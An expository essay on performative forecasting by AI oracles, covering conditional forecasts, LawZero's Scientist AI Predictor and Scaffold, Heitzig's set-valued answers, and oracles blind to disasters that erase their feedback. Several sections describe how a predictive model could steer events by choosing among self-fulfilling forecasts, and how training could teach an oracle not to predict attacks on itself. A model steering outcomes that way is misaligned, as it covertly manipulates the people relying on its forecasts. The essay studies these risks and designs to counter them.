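Even an honest forecaster can mislead people who ask it the wrong question. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) consider people who use predictions to decide who gets help. In one of their cases, from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, an algorithm trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals had been sending those with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who relied on that prediction to send such a patient home would take away the care that had made the risk low.

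Zezulka and Genin write the outcome as:

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

Y¹ is the outcome if the person gets help, Y⁰ is the outcome if they don't, and D is 1 if they get help and 0 otherwise. A forecast of the actual outcome, Y, includes a guess about what the doctor will do. The records of the patients with asthma mostly show Y¹, but a doctor thinking of sending one of them home needs to know Y⁰. Zezulka and Genin argue that forecasters should report both Y¹ and Y⁰.

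They reject a self-consistent forecast for this purpose. A forecast for patients with asthma would have to predict middling results to be right after doctors had read it. Doctors would then give some of the patients intensive care, and the results would be middling. They also reject choosing forecasts for their good effects, because staff who noticed that someone had skewed the figures would stop trusting them, and people with different goals couldn't use the figures to settle an argument.

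Their other case involves such an argument, over how caseworkers should allocate a limited number of training places among people who have just lost their jobs. Some want to give the places to those most likely to stay unemployed, while others think this wastes them on people whom training can't help. A forecast of "high risk" doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show whether training would lower that risk. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin had estimated each person's prospects with and without training. They found that training the people at highest risk would narrow the gap between women's and men's job prospects without raising overall long-term unemployment, because those people benefited more from training. Both camps could accept that policy, although the authors warn that such agreement isn't always possible.

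They assume that reporting Y⁰ and Y¹ doesn't change either of them. But a doctor who hears that a patient will do well in hospital might become complacent, or a patient who overhears a grim figure might respond worse to treatment. They think these effects are usually small if the person deciding is not the person giving the treatment and the figures stay private. That is plausible for a hospital admission but much less so for a flood warning or a public statement about a bank. They also accept that the effects of help that nobody has tried are hard to predict with statistical methods. And they assume that the forecaster reports its best estimates, so their case for conditional forecasts doesn't remove the need for a remedy like Hudson's.

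### Actions that nobody takes and responses that nobody lists

Hudson's theorem guarantees correct forecasts only for the action that the decision-maker takes. In the A and B example, both forecasters could give B any probability of success from 0 to just under 0.6 without changing her choice or losing anything under the Brier score. If A then became unavailable, she might choose B, believing it had a 59% chance of success. Extreme errors are riskier for a forecaster. Under the logarithmic score, for instance, if one forecaster gave B a probability of 0, a rival could give a forecast high enough to get B chosen and make an unlimited expected gain.

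A decision-maker could test the forecasts for actions she would not otherwise take by always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree. In theory this makes the forecasters honest about every action, but small random errors in their forecasts would then determine what she does. She could more practically randomise only among the actions she is willing to take. With competing forecasters, this is enough to reward honesty about all of those actions, and she never has to try a catastrophic one. However, she still never tests the forecasts for the actions she rules out.

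The list of actions can also be too coarse. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what he would order. A forecaster could predict that he won't enjoy his meal, which leads him to order something cheap and makes the prediction come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant solves this problem but makes the list very long. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons.

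Listing more of the decision-maker's own options doesn't account for what other people might do. Schumer addressed his letters about IndyMac to regulators, but depositors read them too. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail if regulators lend it money and the chance if they do nothing. Depositors react to the second figure, so the true risk if regulators do nothing depends on the figure published. That figure then has the same problems as an ordinary public forecast.

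The forecaster could add the depositors' behaviour to the conditions and state the chance that the bank will fail if they withdraw $1 billion. That chance may well be the same whatever the forecaster announces. But regulators would also need to know how likely depositors are to withdraw $1 billion, which depends on the forecast they have just read.

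## Taking away the forecaster's choice among several right answers

In the earlier bank example, forecasts of a 5% and a 99% chance of failure were both self-consistent. Heitzig argues that the danger in such cases comes from the choice between the answers, not from the influence either would have. Influence is the purpose of consulting an oracle, because people want its answer to help them decide what to do. But the question "how likely is the bank to fail?" gives no grounds for preferring 5% to 99%, and whatever determines that choice also largely determines whether the bank survives.

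### How the choice could go wrong

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes people asking a model to predict a share price a year ahead. If they trade on its answer, a forecast of a fall can cause the sell-off that makes it right. A model that picks this forecast over another that would also have come true is selecting an action for an effect on the world that its users never asked for.

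Users could refuse to act on a forecast that leads to a terrible outcome, which would stop the forecast from being right. According to the paper, this gives the model an incentive to search for predictable futures that merely look good to readers. Even a forecast that looks bad can come true if each reader gains by acting on it. For example, a depositor who expects a bank run is better off withdrawing early, although depositors as a group would be better off if nobody withdrew.

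A forecaster might also settle on 99% because extreme outcomes score well or because of where its training started. Oesterheld and colleagues mention avoiding the choice by ensuring that only one forecast is self-consistent and that this forecast is safe. Deposit insurance might do this for a bank by giving depositors less reason to run, but AI developers can't provide it.

### A Predictor with no stake in the outcome

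The Scientist AI programme, based at the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, aims to build a forecaster with no preferences about which of several right answers to give. An early proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), split the system into a world model, which weighs causal theories by how well they explain the data, and an inference machine, which turns those theories into probabilities. The system is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting beliefs and its data. This target has only one solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.

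*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the design and calls its forecasting part the Predictor. The Predictor's training text records most claims as statements that somebody made, so "the bank is sound" becomes "the bank's chairman said that the bank is sound". The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, rather than learn to imitate people who write with goals.

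No part of the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers therefore may not choose between saved versions by their live records, since that kind of selection led to steering in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. They may add observed consequences to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary facts. The rule does not bind customers, who would apply a similar selection from outside if they abandoned forecasters with poor live records.

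The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, proposes asking it for the probability of an event if it were to output q, for many values of q. The Predictor treats q as an intervention, as if somebody outside had set the answer. Suppose it normally announces 90% only when a bank's accounts look terrible. If it treated "I announced 90%" as evidence, it would infer that the accounts were terrible. Under an intervention, the announcement can change its beliefs about what depositors will do next, but not about the accounts beforehand.

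Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions remains an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. Nobody has shown that what a model learns from these situations would apply to a bank's depositors.

Bengio and colleagues also define the absence of preferences mathematically, as a symmetry. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals whatever probability the system announces, anywhere from 25% to 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A system with the goal of moving the marker to position 10 could therefore announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. A predictor with the symmetry can't do this. If its starting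 beliefs treat left and right alike, its forecasts on one side of zero must mirror those on the other, so any pull towards 10 comes with an equal pull towards −10.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. But a symmetrical predictor could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection is also limited because few real choices are as symmetrical as left and right. A bank's failure, for example, has very different causes and effects from its survival. Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to have this symmetry, not every Predictor it produces, and they acknowledge that even this would be hard to verify from the system's behaviour.

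### Written rules for what to release

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides which of the Predictor's answers people see. It looks for a number q that satisfies:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here y is the event, x is the background information and Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is the equation f(p) = p with Q in place of the true response function, so the released forecast is self-consistent only if the Predictor correctly estimates how people will react.

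If no number satisfies the equation, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the evacuation example that is 50%, which is still far from the actual risk. If several numbers satisfy it, the Scaffold must choose by explicit, auditable criteria. Bengio and colleagues would accept, for example, calibration on past data or a preference for the answer with the lower predicted chance of a harm the designers have named. If that harm is the bank's failure, the Scaffold picks 5%.

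The Scaffold also withholds any answer that would raise the odds of the named harm too far above the odds with no answer. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if the system publishes nothing, or odds of 1 to 9. Announcing 99% would change the odds to 99 to 1, an 891-fold increase that any sensible limit would block. Announcing 5% would lower the odds, so this check would allow it. The check assumes that publishing nothing is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say other cases need separate analysis. Banks could be such a case, since depositors might take a missing forecast as a warning.

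A Scaffold that always prefers the safer forecast is steering events, but it does so openly, so people can inspect its criteria and object to them. That is an advantage over a preference hidden inside a neural network. This approach works best where people agree on what counts as harm. Most people would want a bank to survive, but voters in an election may see the other side's victory as the harm.

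### What the safety theorem proves and assumes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, calls it a formal safety case. The central theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after the Scaffold's check, would raise the odds of the named harm by more than a set amount. If Predictors with random initial settings are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

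The proof only takes a weighted average over the groups. The rest of the argument depends on C and R being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They say that neither can be directly computed in practice. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, and R to be small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor screens a chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

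Bengio and colleagues call that figure illustrative. Their theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the figure depends heavily on independence. A model that misjudges one vulnerable user may misjudge the others for the same reason. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be 1%.

The theorem also offers little reassurance about bank runs. The argument for a small R applies to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, but one alarming forecast may be enough to start a run, so the Scaffold's rules have to protect against that. The theorem measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't help with dangers that don't show up in the data. It also doesn't cover misuse, or several Predictors whose answers affect one another, the situation that undermined the two flood agencies' counterfactual oracles.

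The paper's case for accuracy also depends on a large assumption, that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on most of the questions people ask. If they do, it follows easily that confident answers the posterior doesn't support become rare. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the programme as work under way, and the later paper gives only requirements for converting the training text, not a finished method.

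### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig presents his proposal as a complement to this design. His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. The preprint is theoretical and includes no experiments with people who read forecasts.

Heitzig considers it too weak to require only that the event's true probability lie in the set once the oracle has announced it. The answer "between 0% and 100%" always meets that requirement. If 10% and 90% are both self-consistent, a set containing only 10% and a set containing only 90% both meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who act on part of the answer, such as a cautious investor who hears "10% to 40%" and plans for 10%.

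Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly those probabilities that can result when people act on some part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C is the announced set, C′ is any subset of C, including C itself and the empty set, and f(C′) is the event's probability after people act on C′. The empty set stands for the oracle giving no answer, so every such C contains the baseline, which is the event's probability in that case.

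Many sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. It can build that set from the bottom:

1. Start with the baseline.
2. Add the probability that would result if people acted on the baseline.
3. Add the results of acting on each number found so far, and on each combination of them.
4. Continue until no new numbers appear, or include the values that the numbers approach if they never stop.

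This works if people's reactions change continuously with the answer. Even if the reactions don't, a smallest set exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which requires that the function never decrease. That condition excluded self-defeating forecasts of a single number, but it always holds for sets, because enlarging a set adds parts that people could act on and removes none.

In the evacuation example, no single forecast was right, but the set containing just 10% and 90% is. Officials who act on 90% evacuate, which makes the probability 10%, while officials who act on 10% stay put, which makes it 90%. However they react to the pair, the resulting probability is one of the two. When a forecast has no effect on the event, as with the height of a tide, the set contains a single probability.

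### The startup example

Heitzig sets the baseline at 40% for the founder's startup described earlier, where 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent forecasts. Under his invented formula, people who act on a forecast of 40% reduce the startup's chance to 31%, and acting on 31% reduces it to 23%. The sequence continues through 17% and 14% towards 10%. Repeated correction leads to 10% from any starting forecast between 10% and 80%, and to 90% from any starting forecast above 80%.

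The smallest set therefore stays in the lower region. It covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%, and leaves out 80% and 90%. If the oracle must give one unbroken range, the smallest is 10% to 40%. Heitzig proves that the smallest range runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. The proof assumes that the response function is continuous and never falls, and that the reaction to a range stays within the span of reactions to its individual values. For the analyst's bank, with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p and a baseline of 10%, the range would be 10% to 25%.

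Heitzig also offers an even-handed rule, under which the forecaster reports the smallest set containing the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the startup, that set is 10% to 90%.

### The choice of rule

Both rules remove the oracle's choice, but someone still has to choose which rule it follows. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision and leaves open which rule is better. His formula shows how much the choice matters to the founder. In it, he assumes that a wide range unsettles people and pulls the startup's chance back towards 40%.

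| Rule fixed in advance | Answer | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | None | 40% |
| Pick the self-consistent forecast with the least risk of failure | 90% | 90% |
| Pick the self-consistent forecast nearest 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Start at the baseline and correct repeatedly | 10% | 10% |
| Report the smallest range | 10% to 40% | 22% |
| Report the even-handed range | 10% to 90% | 41% |

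An auditor could check that an oracle had followed any of these rules. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that "commits the least about the future", which could mean the one nearest 50%. That rule would select 80%, the least stable of the three, because investors who thought the probability was slightly lower would start a slide towards 10%.

The rule moves discretion from the oracle to the developer who writes it. This is still an improvement if the developer fixes one rule for all questions before knowing what they will be, because favouring a particular startup or bank is then much harder. Heitzig's rules also have the merit of treating success and failure alike. A founder would probably prefer the rule that minimises harm, which deliberately treats them differently.

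A small change in the baseline can also change the smallest range a lot. If the startup's chance with no answer were 79%, the range would be 10% to 79%, but at 81% it would be 81% to 90%. A slight bias in the oracle's estimate of the baseline could therefore change which answer the founder gets, even if the oracle follows the rule exactly.

### When a set doesn't settle the decision

In the coastal district, where f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p and the risk without a forecast is 60%, the smallest range is 30% to 60% if residents react to a range as they would to its midpoint. An official who evacuates at 50% can't tell from this range whether to evacuate. The pair "10% or 90%" doesn't help the officials in the evacuation example either. They need to know which number goes with evacuating, and a conditional forecast would show this.

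Sets are better suited to screening. Heitzig suggests that a system such as the Scaffold could release an answer if even the highest estimate of harm was within its limit, and otherwise withhold the answer or refer it to people. A wide range of estimates then leads to caution, and nobody has to choose a single number from it.

The guarantee for people who act on part of the set is also limited to the case where everyone acts on the same part, as if the oracle had announced only that part. If half the investors plan for 10% and half for 90%, the outcome of their combined actions could fall outside the set.

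### Reactions to answers that nobody has given

The oracle can't compute any of these sets without knowing how people would react to answers it will never publish. With whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible ranges, counting single numbers. If an answer can be any combination of values, 20 values allow more than a million answers. For each question, the oracle sees how people react to only one answer.

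Heitzig proposes training a network to predict the outcome of any hypothetical answer, then using a separate search over those predictions to find the set. Developers would score the network only on the outcomes of answers that people had heard, and would not let the search's choice of answer affect the network's training. This gives the network no reward for steering. However, it provides no data on how people would react to answers they never heard, and Heitzig lists how to estimate those reactions as an open question.

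The gap is especially awkward for this design. The whole set is built from investors' reactions to single-number forecasts, such as 40%, but an oracle that always publishes ranges never records those reactions. Developers could measure the baseline by occasionally withholding an answer, as a counterfactual oracle does. To measure the other reactions, they would have to publish some answers they did not believe.

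An error could then go unnoticed. Suppose the true dividing line for the startup is 35%, not 80%. Correcting repeatedly from the 40% baseline would lead up to 90%, so the right range would be 40% to 90%. An oracle that wrongly put the line at 80% would announce 10% to 40%, and that gloomy forecast might well keep the startup's chance in that range. The outcomes would agree with the forecast, so the founder would never learn that a different answer could have been right.

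## Events that would end the forecaster's own feedback

Some events also destroy the record of what happened. In Armstrong's 2019 contest, Wei Dai warned that an oracle could not predict disasters severe enough to disable its feedback, and that it "might give a false sense of security". In his "Pre-crime" entry, he made the same point about crimes that disable the oracle or its feedback. He thought this mattered most to people who wanted to defend the oracle itself or prevent crimes that threaten humanity, such as somebody running an unauthorised physics experiment.

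The oracle needs no bad motive for this to happen, because some disasters leave no outcome to train it on.

### How large the error is

Suppose an agency forecasts severe floods at 1,000 coastal sites. Each site has one gauge, which reports at the end of the year whether the site flooded. The true risk of a severe flood at each site is 2% a year, and nine in ten of these floods sweep the gauge away. In a typical year 20 sites flood, but only two of their gauges report it, while the gauges at the other 980 sites all report no flood. A forecaster trained on these reports would therefore have data on 2 floods in 982 cases, a rate of 0.2%.

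In general, let q be the probability of the disaster and s the probability that feedback survives it. Cases without a disaster make up a share 1 − q of the total, and all of them get a score. Disasters with a score make up a share qs. The rate that the forecaster learns is therefore:

qs / (qs + 1 − q)

This announcement also gets the best Brier score. The total loss on the scored cases is proportional to qs(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals the learned rate. Other proper scoring rules give the same optimum, because under all of them the best forecast matches the frequency among the scored cases.

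With q = 0.02 and s = 0.1, the formula gives 0.002/0.982, or about 0.002, so the forecast is about a tenth of the true probability. With s = 0, the forecast is zero even for a disaster that happens half the time. Equivalently, the learned odds are the true odds multiplied by s.

| True probability | Learned if half of disasters leave a record | Learned if 1 in 10 does | Learned if 1 in 100 does |
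|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 0.99% |

### Why more scores don't correct it

After ten years the agency would have about 20 recorded floods in 9,820 reports. Its estimate would still be 0.2%, which is wrong, but the standard error would have fallen from 0.14 to 0.05 percentage points. More data of the same kind make a forecaster more certain of the estimate without correcting it.

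A calibration test would not expose the error either, because floods happen 0.2% of the time at the scored sites with a forecast of 0.2%. Severe floods are a blind spot for this forecaster, meaning that it understates their probability and its scores cannot reveal the error.

The same scores would also fit very different risks. A flood risk of 0.2% with indestructible gauges, a risk of 2% with one gauge in ten surviving, and a risk of 17% with one in a hundred surviving all produce the same reports. The agency needs to know s to calculate the true risk, but it can't estimate s from the scored cases.

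Statisticians face a similar problem when only some of the true cases of a condition are labeled. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of disease, where a sick person's decision to see a doctor depends on their money and how bad their symptoms are. The chance that a true case gets a label, which the survey calls the propensity score, corresponds to s and can differ from case to case. For floods it probably falls as the water rises, so the forecaster would understate the worst floods most.

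Making the forecaster a counterfactual oracle doesn't help. With an erasure probability of ε, the learned rate becomes εqs / (εqs + ε(1 − q)), and ε cancels. The problem here is that the outcome affects the record, and erasure only prevents the forecast from affecting the outcome. Withholding answers could even make feedback less likely to survive, since a warning might have prompted somebody to move the gauge or guard the oracle.

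### What the event destroys

A flood that sweeps away a gauge stops only the gauge's record. The forecaster still runs, and somebody can drive to the site and look. Even without a visit, the agency can put bounds on the flood rate by counting the gauges that failed to report. If none of the 18 sites with missing reports flooded, the rate was 0.2%, and if all of them did, it was 2%. This range widens when gauges also fail for reasons other than flooding. If another 50 gauges had broken at dry sites, the agency could say only that between 0.2% and 7% of sites had flooded.

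Other events destroy the forecaster itself, so it never learns from the outcome. Examples are a fire in its only data centre and the kind of attack that Dai had in mind. If its developers survive, they can include the event in a successor's training data, but a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to build a successor.

A third difficulty is delay, which can push the error in either direction. If the question is whether a dam will fail within 30 years, a failure settles it at once, but a "no" can't be confirmed until the 30 years are up. A developer who scores only the settled questions after five years will be training entirely on failures, and the forecasts will be far too high. If she instead counts every standing dam as a "no", they will be too low. The general formula multiplies the true odds by s/t, where s is the chance that a case with the event gets a score and t is the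 chance that a case without it does. Data loss that affects both kinds of case equally leaves the odds unchanged.

Economists sometimes predict slow outcomes from early signs, a technique called the surrogate index. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang compared its estimates with the actual results of nine long-running trials in development economics. The technique needs earlier cases that link early signs to the final outcome. No such cases exist for a type of disaster that has never happened, though they may for an old dam design.

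### Lessons from bail decisions

Judges create a similar gap in the data when they decide who gets bail. A court may want to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recounts that Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem in 2017 under the name "selective labels". In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the same obstacle to testing AI advisers in general: the test data come from the decision system that people hope to improve.

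The bail researchers could partly get around the lack of outcomes for detained defendants because some judges are stricter than others. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge sometimes releases a defendant whom a strict judge would have detained. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju and colleagues used this variation to compare an algorithm's recommendations with judges' decisions, and found that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing repeat offending.

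A disaster that destroys its own record is harder to handle. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two assumptions to recover exact answers from data with missing outcomes. The first is that, among cases with the same observed characteristics, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on what the outcome was. The second, called strict overlap, is that every type of case has at least some minimum chance of a recorded outcome. When the disaster itself removes the record, the first assumption fails by definition. When s is zero, there is also no equivalent of a lenient judge to find.

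In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain why standard adjustments for a biased sample often fail even when the gaps in the outcome data are milder and the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes by assuming that a certain kind of case would have ended badly if many experts consistently turn it down.

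A participant in Armstrong's contest suggested a similar repair for Dai's oracle. The operators would immediately score each answer as if an attack were going to happen, then correct the score later if they still could. A successful attack would prevent the correction, so the provisional score would stand. For the flood agency, this means treating each missing report as a flood. Doing so gives the true rate of 2% when only floods cause missing reports, but 7% when 50 other gauges have broken.

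The repair works only if the training process survives the event. According to another comment in the thread, an oracle trained by machine learning would still learn not to predict successful attacks, because it keeps running only in histories where that prediction went unrewarded. In those histories, every provisional "attack" result used to score the oracle was later reversed.

### The anthropic shadow

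The formula for the learned rate had already appeared in a dispute about human extinction. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate catastrophes that would leave no observers, because nobody can find such a catastrophe in their own past. In one of its examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period (q = 0.5), and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption (s = 0.1). By the formula above, survivors looking back would typically find eruptions in only one period in 11, a rate 5.5 times too low.

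Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. If the risk is 50%, survivors will probably find eruptions in one period in 11. But it doesn't follow that survivors who find eruptions in one period in 11 should think the risk is 50%, because long survival is itself evidence of a low risk. Suppose they find k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving one, the probability of that particular history is:

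Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last factor doesn't contain P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits best. The rest is the formula for a biased coin that lands heads k times in n flips, and the best-fitting value of P is k/n, the observed frequency. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Once you have counted the heads, you can't learn anything more about the coin from the dog's silence.

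The same reasoning applies to an oracle that an attack could destroy. Suppose nine in ten attacks would destroy it, and it has lasted 1,000 rounds with two attacks on record. If attacks came in 2% of rounds, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 77 million. If they came in 0.2% of rounds, the chance would be about one in six. Given that the oracle survived, two recorded attacks are about 16 times more likely at the higher rate, but survival is about 13 million times more likely at the lower one. Its operators should conclude that the rate is close to 0.2%, which is also the rate the oracle has learned.

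This argument doesn't apply to the flood forecaster. It keeps running whatever happens to the gauges, so its survival is no evidence about floods. It is like someone in another of Thomas's examples, who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, which tells her little or nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. Dai's examples were of disasters that disable the oracle or its training, but his warning is better supported when the oracle survives and only the record is lost.

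The contrast is greatest when s is zero. If an event is always fatal to an oracle, surviving 1,000 rounds gives the oracle some evidence about the event's probability, since a 0.3% risk per round would have left only a 5% chance of surviving that long. Thomas grants that an observed frequency of zero is probably an underestimate, but the same is true of the frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. However, if every flooded gauge is lost and the agency discards the blanks, 1,000 dry reports are no evidence that the risk of flooding is low.

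Thomas's reply is persuasive for one history seen from the inside, but it gives a forecaster only limited reassurance. Survival is strong evidence of a low risk only if it has lasted long enough that a high risk would probably have ended it. In a model of natural extinction that Thomas discusses, humanity's 200,000 years of survival are a million times more probable under a yearly risk of one in 100 million than under a risk of seven in 100,000. An oracle facing a 1% yearly risk of destruction would have a 97% chance of surviving its first three years, so its survival would provide almost no evidence about the risk. A quiet past is also weak evidence about a danger that has only just appeared, and Thomas notes that people have little evidence about novel kinds of catastrophe. A customer who compares only the oracles still in business has a sample that excludes those that were destroyed.

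Commenters discussed Thomas's argument under a forum post by Eli Rose (2024) that shares the paper's title. One of them, Trammell, considered two equally likely hypotheses, a 50% yearly risk of extinction and a 10% one. After a year of survival, the probability of the higher-risk hypothesis falls to 5/14, or about 36%. If the world can last at most two years, the two leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence agree on that figure. Lukas Finnveden replied that the theories give slightly different answers when there are several planets, and that a real anthropic shadow might arise if people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of their civilisation's history. He thought this comparison was strange and found no argument for it in the 2010 paper.

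### Attacks that fail

A commenter in the contest thread pointed out that an oracle could learn to predict failed attacks, because they leave records, even if it never learned to predict successful ones. Its operators could treat a forecast of a failed attack as an alarm, while remembering that the attack might well succeed.

The oracle's forecast would be low even in a week when an attack was much more likely than usual. Suppose nine in ten attacks succeed, and the chance of an attack is 0.2% in an ordinary week but 30% this week. The oracle would put the chance of a failed attack at 0.02% in an ordinary week and 4% this week. An operator who took 4% at face value might do nothing, but one who knew the usual figure would see that it had risen about two hundredfold. As long as the share of attacks that fail stays constant, the oracle's forecasts rank the weeks correctly by danger.

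That condition is doubtful, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose amateurs have a 10% chance of attacking next week and fail nine times in ten, while professionals have a 30% chance of attacking the week after and fail one time in a hundred. The oracle would forecast a 9% chance of a failed attack in the amateurs' week and a 0.4% chance in the professionals'. Operators who scheduled guards by these forecasts would send most of them home in the more dangerous week.

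A cleverer proposal in the same thread is that, during an erasure, the operators would pick that week's defence budget at random and the oracle would have to predict which budget they had picked. Suppose a coin decides between a low budget, under which an attack succeeds 90% of the time, and a high one, under which it succeeds 10% of the time. In a safe week, the oracle should give each budget 50%. If an attack is certain, a successful attack will prevent scoring in most low-budget cases, so the best-scoring forecast gives the high budget 90%. The operators can detect the danger by comparing this forecast with the coin's known odds, even though no successful attack appears in the training data.

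This works because the coin tells the operators how many cases of each kind to expect, which they can't learn from scores alone. However, it takes many draws. If the chance of an attack is 2%, the forecast for the high budget moves only from 50% to 50.4%, and the operators would need about 15,000 scored draws for a shift of that size to equal its standard error. They would also have to leave the oracle poorly defended in half of those weeks.

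### Near misses, outside records and agreement

Near misses supply more data than failed attacks alone, but they help estimate only how often a disaster begins, not how often it runs to completion. If a data centre has a small fire in 5% of years, and 2% of small fires spread to the whole building, the yearly risk of losing the building is 0.1%. The developer can estimate the 5% from the centre's own log, but the 2% has to come from buildings that burned down, or from engineering.

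Statisticians can sometimes estimate what they haven't seen from what they have. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the proceedings of a workshop, compares this to reading the first tenth of *Hamlet* and estimating how many different words the rest contains. The method assumes that unseen events will be as well recorded as the observed ones, which is false when an event destroys its own record. At the workshop, David Aldous noted that the methods ignore structure in the data, such as which cities terrorists tend to attack, and another speaker said that people would have to keep redoing the calculations as systems change.

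Keeping a second copy of the record somewhere else raises s directly. If the agency pairs each gauge with a camera on higher ground that records nine in ten of the floods its gauge misses, s rises from 0.1 to 0.91 and the learned rate rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. Of the substitutes, this one works best for local disasters. It helps less with large ones, because a flood big enough to destroy the gauge may destroy the camera too. An outside observer of a single history also gains little. Thomas imagines a Martian who watches Earth and would have survived any eruption there, but argues that she should reach the same estimate as the people on Earth. Outside records help when they cover many cases, including some that ended in disaster.

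Reciprocal scoring doesn't need the outcome, because it scores each forecaster on how close its forecast is to those of other forecasters. One contest entry proposed asking several oracles the same questions and rewarding them both for agreeing with one another and for making predictions that came true. The hope is that the truth is the easiest answer for them to agree on.

Agreement among forecasters doesn't ensure accuracy. If a forecaster's loss is (p − m)², where p is its own forecast and m is the average of the others' forecasts, then any number they all settle on gives them all a perfect score. Forecasters trained on the same gauges will agree on 0.2%, and one that correctly forecasts 2% will lose points. Scoring forecasters this way is more promising when they have different sources of knowledge and can't coordinate, because any agreement is then more likely to be on the correct probability.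 Copies of one language model don't meet that condition.

People who estimate the risk of human extinction have the same problem, since they can't wait for the outcome to check their estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best method. It recommends wider use of structured ways of questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. These methods add knowledge that the record of outcomes doesn't contain, but they can't show which experts were right.

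### What a language model already knows

Dai's warning applies to an oracle that learns about disasters from its own scored outcomes, but a language model has other sources. Thomas points out that researchers estimate the risk of asteroid impacts from the ages and sizes of craters and from scientific modelling, as well as from the fact that no impact has ended life on Earth. A model trained on this work can give a sensible probability for an impact far larger than any in human history. It can also estimate the risk of a fire in its own data centre from fires in other data centres. Newspapers and insurers recorded those fires, so s is much higher for the world's written record than for the forecaster's own log.

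The written record also has gaps. For example, all of it comes from a world that has had no full-scale nuclear war. A contest participant suggested checking how well an ideal predictor of recorded history would do on the Cold War years. If it predicted those years unusually well, it would have learned to expect no nuclear war. By Thomas's argument, some of that confidence would be justified, since decades without such a war are evidence that the risk is lower than people might have feared. How much depends on what other evidence the predictor has about how close the two sides came to war.

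Later training can gradually remove this knowledge. Suppose a language model starts with a well-founded forecast of 2% for floods at the agency's sites, and the agency then trains it on the surviving reports. Floods appear in 0.2% of those reports, so training lowers the forecast, on average, until it reaches 0.2%. Choosing between finished versions by score has the same effect, because a version that forecasts 0.2% outscores one that forecasts 2% on any batch of cases without a flood. A batch of 100 has an 82% chance of containing no flood if it comes from the surviving reports, compared with 13% if the reports were complete. A model trained on thousands of questions in which the worst never happened might also underestimate the risk of disasters that none of those questions mentioned.

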